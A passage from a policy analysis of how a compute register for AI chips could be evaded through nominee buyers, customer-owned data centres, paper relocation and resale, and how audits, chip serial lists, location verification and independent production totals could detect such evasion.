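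For the register, that would mean flagging any buyer with more than 15,800,000 TPP, a tenth of what the 90-day training run needs. A buyer who wanted 200,000,000 TPP would then need at least 13 nominal owners to avoid being flagged, compared with two if the threshold were 158,000,000. The method used for the earlier ceilings gives a maximum of 14,000 customers above the lower threshold, and the true number would be far lower. Software could rank them, and officials could start with new customers that have a single individual owner and no known product.

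The buyer still has to pay for the chips and use them, and both can reveal that the companies are linked. A retired driver is unlikely to have USD 5.5 million a year for computing power, so the money for all three contracts may come from one account. The same engineers may log in to all three clusters. If the clusters train one model together, the heavy traffic between them also suggests a link, though a buyer could avoid this traffic by using the clusters one after another.

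Tang and Tran warn that to look for such connections, cloud providers would have to compare payments, access times and patterns of use across accounts, and that most of the customers they watched would be researchers, start-ups and ordinary companies. A register could limit this monitoring by requiring the comparison only after it has flagged a group of customers. Providers would then keep their logs and hand over nothing about anyone else, though they would need clear rules on how long to keep the logs.

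### A data centre that belongs to its customer

Tax evaders can avoid being reported by owning a financial institution, because banks leave other financial institutions to report their own customers. Democratic staff of the US Senate Finance Committee called this the "shell bank loophole" in a 2022 report on Robert Brockman, a Texas software billionaire. Prosecutors had charged Brockman in 2020 with hiding about USD 2 billion of income. He pleaded not guilty and died before his trial.

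An evader sets up an offshore company and registers it with the IRS as a foreign financial institution. The company shows its registration number to a real bank when it opens an account, and the bank then stops looking for the company's owner. The company is supposed to report its own customers to the IRS, but its only customer is the evader. According to the Senate staff, the IRS gave these registrations very little scrutiny.

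The legal scholars Noam Noked and Zachary Marcone showed in *Closing the "Shell Bank" Loophole* (2023) that the CRS has the same gap. The CRS partly closes it by requiring banks to treat a professionally managed investment entity in a non-participating country as passive and report its controlling persons. But an evader can instead choose a participating country that supervises its institutions badly.

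The equivalent for compute is a data centre that its main customer controls. Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 H100s to a new cloud company in Malaysia whose only customer also owns it. If the register copies the CRS, Nvidia leaves the reporting to the cloud company, which is supposed to rent the chips to others. If the cloud company then reports nothing or invents a dozen small customers, the register shows no large buyer.

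Many honest companies would also have to report on themselves. Google, for example, runs its AI laboratory on its own hardware, but every government knows that it has a large one. The loophole is dangerous when nobody outside knows that the seller and the customer are the same.

Looking through every layer of ownership would expose the Malaysian company if the customer owned its shares openly, but a customer can also gain influence over a data centre without owning any of it. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged IT and network equipment to Apex in June 2024. The pledge, which was still active in November 2026, gave Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix failed to meet certain obligations.

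Culper Research, an American short seller, has alleged that Alibaba may have used Apex to channel billions of dollars into Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's shares fell, so its claim needs independent support. The pledge itself is in Malaysian corporate records, and it is not unusual, because anyone who pays a large deposit may want security. But a customer that has supplied much of the money, reserved capacity for years and has a claim on the machines could have as much influence as an owner. None of the ownership tests described earlier would necessarily detect that influence.

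A compute register should record who financed the chips and who holds security over them. Officials could easily check this in countries that keep a register of charges over company assets, as Malaysia does.

The more important remedy, suggested earlier, is to have chip makers and resellers report their sales to data centres too. If a company received 10,000 H100s and reported renting out 2,000, officials would ask about the other 8,000. When one customer rents more than half of a data centre's capacity, the government could also require an independent auditor to confirm who the customer is and how it uses that capacity.

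### An owner who moves on paper

Because CRS records go to the holder's country of residence, an evader can benefit by appearing to live somewhere else. Some countries grant citizenship or residence in return for an investment or a donation. A wealthy German could buy a passport from a Caribbean state, rent an address there and show both to a bank in Singapore. The bank would report the account to the Caribbean state instead of to Germany. The passport does not change where the customer owes tax, but it makes a false self-certification agree with the other documents.

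Dominika Langenmayr and Lennard Zyska looked for signs of this in *Escaping the Exchange of Information* (2023). They found that bank deposits in tax havens rose after a country began offering citizenship by investment. They call the evidence indirect, since the data cover total deposits between pairs of countries and cannot show who bought a passport or why.

The OECD responded in 2018 by publishing a list of high-risk schemes. It also suggested that banks ask customers whether they obtained residence through such a scheme, where else they have a right to live, whether they spent more than 90 days in another country that year, and where they filed a tax return. An evader can lie about these things too, but has to invent more facts that the bank might check.

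Moving a company on paper is easier than moving a person. The US remote-access rule depends on where the ultimate parent is headquartered, so a group with Chinese customers, engineers and money has a reason to put that headquarters elsewhere. So many Chinese businesses have set up in Singapore, partly to reduce the risks from US-China tension, that the practice is called "Singapore-washing", as AsiaOne notes. Some really do move their managers and staff, but others may leave nearly everyone in China and move only the parent company's registered office.

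This arrangement would do less harm to a central index than to a copy of the CRS. The index would still add up the contracts, because the company's LEI and the owner's date and place of birth would stay the same. The index might alert the wrong home government or fail to show a link to an embargoed country, but the countries that host the sellers would learn the total.

A seller could adapt the OECD's questions to companies by asking where most of the engineers work, where the directors live, where the money comes from, and whether the company has moved or changed its name in the past five years. A cloud provider could check the answer about engineers against its login records. The question about names would have been useful in the case of Megaspeed, which was called 7Road International until March 2023.

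### Resale after an honest first sale

Reselling chips or subletting rented capacity can make the seller's record misleading even if it was entirely correct when filed, whereas in the other arrangements the record is misleading from the start. Banks rarely have this problem, because a customer cannot hand a bank account to someone else without the bank's help. If the customer moves abroad or the company gets a new owner, the CRS requires the bank to obtain a new self-certification when it learns of the change. A chip seller has no such continuing contact with the customer once the servers have left its warehouse.

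A Singapore case shows how quickly servers can become hard to trace. In early 2025, Singapore police arrested three people suspected of misrepresenting the final destination of AI servers worth USD 390 million. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud that February. The servers contained Nvidia chips and had gone to Malaysia, according to Grunewald and Fist, but where they ended up has not been established publicly. The charges are allegations. In November 2026, Singapore was investigating four people charged with chip fraud in a case unrelated to Megaspeed, and this may be the same case. At USD 50,000 per chip, the price in the earlier Malaysian case, USD 390 million would buy about 7,800 H100s, or 123,000,000 TPP.

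American prosecutors have brought more cases. A joint statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice lists 17 defendants in six investigations, all charged in connection with smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars. Supermicro, whose servers appear in several press reports about smuggling, says it follows all US export rules. Nvidia has said that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit".

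Grunewald and Fist propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. The register could adopt the same rule for large quantities. A company that bought 1,000 chips would have to report their sale, as car owners do in many countries, and would remain responsible for the chips until it did. An honest company replacing its old chips would have little difficulty complying. A smuggler who didn't report a sale would have to explain where the chips were when officials asked to see them.

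Subletting is easier to control because the cloud provider can still cut off access. Tang and Tran note that the US licences for selling H200 chips to China already require buyers to disclose their remote users. They also report that Chinese companies have used intermediaries in permissive countries to hide their identity from cloud providers. A register could treat every customer that sublets more than 1,000,000 TPP as a compute seller that must itself report. If the intermediary is in a country outside the register, the provider should either refuse to supply it or get the final customer's details first.

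Long chains of contracts can still obscure who is using the chips. The Straits Times reported that Megaspeed's documents include about USD 300 million in cloud agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. Such agreements are common within corporate groups, but each one adds a company between the chips and their user, so the record should show which earlier contract the capacity came from.

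### What a paper company cannot hide

One possible objection is that shell arrangements matter little because a frontier training run is too big to hide. Ten thousand H100s need about 13 megawatts, roughly the average consumption of 11,000 American homes. They also need a building, cooling equipment, a grid connection and technicians, none of which a paper company has.

A government can find a large data centre from planning applications, electricity contracts or satellite images, whatever the owner's name, so a big facility is hard to keep secret, at least in a country whose authorities want to find it. But finding the site doesn't identify the customer. A 500-megawatt campus could house 38 clusters of 10,000 H100s, which all look alike from outside. One of the 316-chip contracts in the invented example would use less than a thousandth of the campus's power.

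The people who train a model don't have to be near the chips either, because they can log in remotely from the real buyer's office. Megaspeed reported USD 3 billion in assets for 2024, but its Singapore office showed no signs of activity when journalists visited in October 2025, according to Cheong and Liang. Even an empty office is weak evidence that a company is a shell, because a company that rents out equipment in other countries might not need a busy one.

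Physical evidence is most useful for checking whether chips are where the register says they are. It would help catch a data centre that understates its customers' use, because its electricity bill would be too high for the rentals it reports. It would also help catch resale, because the building would hold too few chips. But the Malaysian broker rented space just to show to inspectors, so inspectors would have to return without notice and compare serial numbers.

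Inspectors would also have to choose their visits carefully. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single US export control officer covered all of South-east Asia and Australasia. The register could help by listing the sites where a new company without a known product holds thousands of chips. Once smuggled chips reach China, foreign inspectors have almost no chance of seeing them.

A single large cluster is easy to see and leaves a single large record. A buyer could instead split the compute across many small clusters, which are easier to overlook, but this requires more sellers, nominees and payments, each of which may leave evidence or produce a witness.

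| Arrangement | CRS rules as written | Full ownership look-through | Inspection or hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company buys for someone else | Misses the real buyer, because a trading company's owners are not reported | Catches a real buyer who owns the company, but not one behind a nominee | Catches chips that have left the site, but payment records are better evidence of who is behind the purchase |
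| Several buyers with different owners on paper | Misses the connection | Misses it if the nominees legally own the companies | Helps little; payments, logins and network traffic may connect the companies |
| A data centre belongs to its customer | Misses it, because the data centre reports on itself | Catches ownership through shares, but not influence through loans or pledges | Catches unreported use, if officials compare the chips on site with the reported rentals |
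| The owner or parent moves on paper | Sends the record to the wrong country | Catches the total in a central index, but may miss the link to the original country | Helps little; login records and questions about staff are more useful |
| Resale or subletting after an honest first sale | Misses it | Misses it unless the buyer reports the resale | Catches missing chips; for subletting, the provider's access records are needed |

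## Checking the register against independent totals

A buyer who never registers leaves no faulty record for officials to investigate. Officials can detect missing buyers only by comparing the register with an independently compiled total, such as the number of chips that manufacturers have made. Economists have tried this kind of comparison with the CRS, using estimates of offshore wealth.

### Reported accounts and estimated wealth

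In May 2025, Boas and colleagues published a comparison of this kind for the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute. They asked 34 governments for totals from their CRS records. Nineteen did not reply or refused, some because they thought the exchange agreements forbade sharing the totals. The researchers ended up with figures for 16 countries, which cover about 30% of the wealth that banks reported worldwide.

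The separate wealth estimate comes from a gap in international statistics. If a Dane holds American shares through a Swiss bank, the United States records them as foreign-owned, but neither Denmark nor Switzerland records them as its residents' assets. Economists add up these gaps and attribute most of the total to households that use banks in financial centres.

The two world totals for 2022, nearly EUR 12 trillion in the CRS and USD 11.5 trillion in the estimate, look similar but measure different things. The CRS total includes trading companies' accounts and accounts outside financial centres, such as those people keep after working or studying abroad. It also counts jointly owned accounts more than once.

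To make the figures comparable, the researchers kept only accounts in financial centres that individuals held directly or through passive entities. Five countries could supply this breakdown. Denmark and Slovenia had already corrected for double-counting. For the other three, the researchers also calculated what would happen if the Danish correction, a cut of 41%, applied there too:

| Country | Reported wealth as a share of the estimate | With the Danish correction |
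|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 63% | Already corrected |
| Slovenia | 44% | Already corrected |
| Spain | 63% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 88% | 52% |
| Germany | Above 100% | 72% |
| Average | About 70% | 54% |

Reported wealth is therefore at least 30%, and possibly 46%, below the estimate. Some of the shortfall probably consists of accounts that banks should have reported. But accounts reported under FATCA are missing from the CRS totals, and Slovenia counted only people it had matched to a Slovenian tax number. The wealth estimate could also be wrong. Germany's first figure cannot be a true coverage rate, since banks cannot report more wealth than exists. The Danish correction may not suit Germany, because entities hold 82% of the reported wealth in Denmark and only 50% in Germany.

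### What people did when the exchange began

Boas and colleagues cite four studies of how people responded to the CRS, which found that foreigners' bank deposits in tax havens fell by 12% to 35%. The timing makes it likely that the CRS caused much of the fall, especially where deposits fell more in countries that had agreed to exchange information. But deposit totals do not show where any one owner's money went, a weakness shared by the earlier evidence on the United States. They also do not show whether banks reported the deposits that stayed.

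The Danish study mentioned at the start, *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (2024) by Boas, Johannesen and others, used records of individual accounts, which show what particular taxpayers did. Some brought money home or declared more of their foreign income, and audits improved compliance further. This is stronger evidence of cause than a fall in total deposits. However, it comes from one country with an efficient tax authority, and the data cannot include people whose banks never reported them. The study's estimate that the exchange closed up to 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap is about lost tax, so it does not confirm the 70% average in the table, which is about wealth.

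The British government estimated that 4% of the individuals it had matched to a foreign account record under-declared their foreign income in the 2018–19 tax year. Together they owed about GBP 0.3 billion in unreported tax. The estimate leaves out everyone whose record HMRC could not match and everyone who had no record. It also covers only one year, so it cannot show whether people were less honest before the exchange.

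A compute register could produce equally reassuring figures. If officials checked 300 registered buyers and found that 96% had given correct information, they would still know nothing about the buyers who had not registered. To estimate how much the register missed, they would need to compare it with an independent total of chips produced. Chips are easier to count than offshore wealth because so few companies make them.

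### Adding up the world's chips

Every AI chip that a manufacturer has produced must be somewhere, so officials can write:

chips produced = registered chips + chips below the reporting threshold + chips in non-participating countries + remainder

The remainder includes hidden buyers, but also broken chips, chips in warehouses and mistakes in the other figures. Officials should count each chip once, under its owner. If they also added rental contracts, a chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents would appear twice, much like a joint bank account in the CRS.

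Epoch AI has the best public figures for production and ownership, and its latest breakdown of owners is for the end of 2025. The table combines that breakdown with invented figures for the data that only a real register could supply. The table assumes that the United States takes part and only Chinese companies stay outside.

| Part of the total | H100-equivalents | Where the figure comes from |
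|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 20.0 million | Google's estimated 5 million, divided by its 25% share |
| Registered: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.2 million | Their 71% share |
| Registered: other large owners | 3.3 million | Invented |
| Below the threshold | 0.6 million | Invented |
| Chinese companies | 1.1 million | Their share of just over 5% |
| Remainder | 0.8 million | What is left |

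A remainder of 0.8 million chips would be enough for 80 of the 10,000-chip clusters in the earlier examples. But anyone planning to search for such clusters would first have to ask how accurate the 20 million figure is.

Epoch AI estimates chip sales mostly from financial data. For Nvidia, it divides AI hardware revenue among the different chips, then divides each share by an estimated price. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many chips the company had sold outside China up to that October, so Epoch AI could check its results. It had estimated 4.3 million chips for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and Huang reported 4 million. The two figures are not fully independent, because Epoch AI took his disclosure into account when it estimated Hopper prices. For the newer Blackwell generation, Epoch AI estimated 2.54 million and Huang reported 3 million,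 so the estimate was about 15% too low. That is a good result for an outside estimate, but the missing 460,000 chips are equivalent to about a million H100s.

If the total were wrong by 15%, the error would be 3 million H100-equivalents, and the true remainder could be anywhere from less than zero to 3.8 million. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s is 0.05% of world production, so 300 of them would fit within the error. All the computing power that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would also fit within it.

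The estimates for Google's chips are no more precise. Epoch AI puts their capacity at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than Anthropic's total estimated use.

Mismatched dates cause further errors. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when its maker records the sale, but the first customer may be a server assembler, and the chip may not start running in a data centre for weeks or months. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* estimates that the chip designer Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, ending the production count two weeks later than the registration count would add about 300,000 H100-equivalents to the remainder.

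Totals also go out of date quickly. The published world total was just over 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the error stays at 15%, the amount of compute that could go undetected within that margin grows just as fast.

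Epoch AI's ownership data also group chips by the company that owns them and do not estimate which country they are in, so nobody can use these data to fill in the row for non-participating countries properly. A register that Malaysia had joined would cover an American company's data centre there, even if the United States had not joined. If the United States stayed out and officials could count only by owner, more than three-quarters of the world's compute would fall into that row, and the sum would be almost useless.

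### Two more sets of books

Officials could reduce these errors by making chip makers and foundries report exact production. They could also compare the result with other records.

Advanced AI chips need a special kind of fast memory that only a few companies make. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of it and an H200 has 141. Epoch AI compares the supply of this memory with the amount that known chips should contain. In the last quarter of 2024, it could not match about 38% of the supply to known chips, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US controls. This comparison could expose a chip maker that under-reported its production. But Epoch AI's memory figures rely on its own estimates of chip sales, so the two sources are not fully independent. For an independent check, memory makers would have to report their sales too.

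Trade statistics offer a check similar to the offshore wealth estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded USD 3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only USD 0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference of USD 3.2 billion would buy about 64,000 H100s at USD 50,000 each. Smuggling would explain the gap, since a smuggler has more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs. But two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as when one counts goods that only pass through a port and the other doesn't.

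Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a more direct estimate. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected cases, Epoch AI estimates a median of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total compute.

Comparing the register with independent totals can reveal chips that nobody registered, but not chips that moved after registration. If a front company in Malaysia registered its purchase and then shipped the chips to China, the register would still count them in Malaysia, and the totals would still match.

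### A record for every chip

Even if officials knew exactly how many chips had been produced, they could not find one hidden buyer by subtracting the registered chips from the total. To notice 10,000 missing chips among 20 million, they would have to account for all but one chip in 2,000, and more chips than that probably break down in ordinary use. A list of serial numbers would solve this problem because officials could see which chips were missing and who had bought them last.

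In *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), the research group Convergence Analysis examined how the United States could create such a list. Chip makers would register each advanced chip, and owners would report each transfer. Registration looked easy because Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, but getting owners to report transfers looked much harder. The United States already requires its own companies to report transfers of some military goods, but it had no precedent for making one foreign company report a sale to another. It would have to threaten to cut off companies that refused, and allies would probably object. The group also warned that the Bureau of Industry and Security lacked the money to enforce the rules.

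The database would be modest in size, since Nvidia's 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips would need fewer records than the nearly 10 million accounts that other countries reported to the United Kingdom for 2022. But a list of only Nvidia and AMD chips would omit Google's own chips, which make up almost a fifth of the world's compute, so Google would have to register those itself.

A serial-number list also depends on someone reporting each move. A smuggler will not do that, so officials need a way to check where the chips are.

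### Checking a chip's location

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location software. The company said the free tool should help with "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). A new head of compliance will report to Jensen Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

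EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains that the software combines data from the servers with the time that messages take to travel. The travel time limits how far away a chip can be, because a signal in an optical fibre covers only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted computer in Kuala Lumpur sends a question to a chip and receives the answer five milliseconds later, the signal travelled at most 500 kilometres each way, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem further away. The method also requires proof that the answer came from that particular chip, because otherwise a chip in Malaysia could answer for one in China.

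NVIDIA's location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by the research centre CSET in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other, or parts of Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru across the strait. For a compute register, the country usually matters most.

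The tool so far runs on a little over 100,000 chips, less than 2% of the 7 million that Huang disclosed, and Nvidia has not announced when the requirement will start. The requirement applies to Nvidia's own customers, so a smuggler who buys from a reseller may never have to install the tool.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some kind of location check compulsory. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, later said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia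 put nothing in writing and did not comment on Foster's account, but its November announcement makes it more believable.

The bill had not become law by 4 December 2026, but it was close. By July, its supporters were trying to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. China's government objected, and Chow (2026) describes the dispute in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures for the first time (Political Wire (2026), *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, and that congressional leaders might release the final text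 within days.

The law might require much less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee approved in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Regular on-site audits could satisfy this requirement instead of a location signal. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the text does not require inspections to be random or unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a serious weakness, given that the Malaysian broker described earlier had already rented space to deceive inspectors. The text also covers only exported chips, so data centres in the United States would need a separate rule.

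### How chip and customer records correct each other

A chip record shows who owns a chip and roughly where it is, while a customer record shows who rents computing power and how much. Both are incomplete, but a false entry in one will often conflict with the other.

The German seller rents 316 H100s to the invented Singapore company. Suppose the chip records show 600 H100s at the seller's data centre. If its customer records add up to 400, it should explain how the other 200 are being used. If they add up to 900, it may have reported customers that don't exist, bought chips that it did not register, or rented the same chips to different customers at different times. Chip-hours would help distinguish these explanations. In a year, 600 chips can supply at most about 5.3 million chip-hours (600 × 8,760), so a seller that reports 6 million has made a mistake or has more chips than it admits.

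Customer records can also correct the chip register. They might show that a Malaysian company is paying to house 1,000 chips that the register still lists under a reseller in Singapore. Officials would then know that someone had failed to report a transfer.

Nvidia may soon hold both kinds of record. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that neoclouds must disclose their customers and how much capacity each needs before Nvidia allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirement. If the report is right, a private company is collecting much of the information a compute register would contain. Faisal attributes the tighter checks to export controls, including the November 2026 rule on remote access.

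Some facts would be missing from both sets of records. If the Singapore company secretly lets someone else use its account, the real user would appear in neither set, even though the German seller's chips are all in Frankfurt and its customer record is accurate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without customer checks or something similar. Even with customer checks, officials would learn who the customer is but not what the computing power is used for.

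It is hard to establish what the chips are used for, even for the best-known owners. Google, Microsoft and Amazon divide their chips among cloud customers, their own AI laboratories and their other products, and Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which of these uses is the largest. To find out how much compute goes into training a new model, officials would have to ask the developer and check its answer against logs from the data centre.

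### What an auditor should test

An auditor could estimate how many buyers are missing by compiling a second list. Suppose the register contains 270 large buyers. Analysts who have not seen it search electricity contracts, company accounts and press reports and find 100, of whom 90 are in the register. If the register contains 90% of all large buyers too, the total is:

270 × 100 ÷ 90 = 300

About 30 buyers are therefore missing from the register. The analysts have found 10 of them, and nobody has found the other 20. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. The calculation assumes that being on one list does not affect the chance of being on the other. Buyers who hide from the register probably also avoid the press, so 30 is more likely to be too low than too high.

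On site visits, checking a small random sample is an effective way to detect missing chips. If 5% of a data centre's registered chips are missing, an inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because 0.95^60 is about 0.05. If only 1% are missing, the inspector needs to look for about 300 to have the same chance.

The earlier suggestion to test matching with invented buyers needs more caution. If officials plant 20 and the register flags all of them, its true success rate could still be as low as 86%, since a register with that rate would flag all 20 about one time in twenty. The planted buyers should also use new methods each time, or officials will only learn to recognise the old ones.

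The auditor should decide in advance which results would be alarming, because otherwise officials will be tempted to explain each one away. The limits below are suggestions, and a real register would need to adjust them after a year or two of data on ordinary errors.

| Test | Result that should cause alarm |
|---|---|
| Compare production of each chip model with registered chips every quarter | A remainder above 1% of production, or a smaller one that grows for three quarters in a row |
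| Look up every serial number that manufacturers have shipped | A batch of 100 or more chips without an owner, or one chip with two owners |
| Ask chips for their location | Many chips at one site stop answering in the same week, or answer too slowly for their stated location |
| Compare each data centre's rentals with its chips | More chip-hours than the chips can supply, or more than a tenth of the chips without a user |
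| Look for 60 random chips at short notice | A single missing chip that the owner cannot explain |
| Compare well-known developers' totals with outside estimates | A total below the low end of the outside range |
| Compile a second list of buyers | An estimate that more than 5% of large buyers are missing |
| Plant invented buyers who try to hide | Any planted buyer that the register fails to flag |
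| Count contracts just below and just above the reporting threshold | Many more contracts at 900,000 to 1,000,000 TPP than at 1,000,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Compare rentals inside and outside the participating countries | A sudden shift to non-participating countries after the register begins |
| Compare two countries' records of the same server trade | Recorded imports several times larger than recorded exports |
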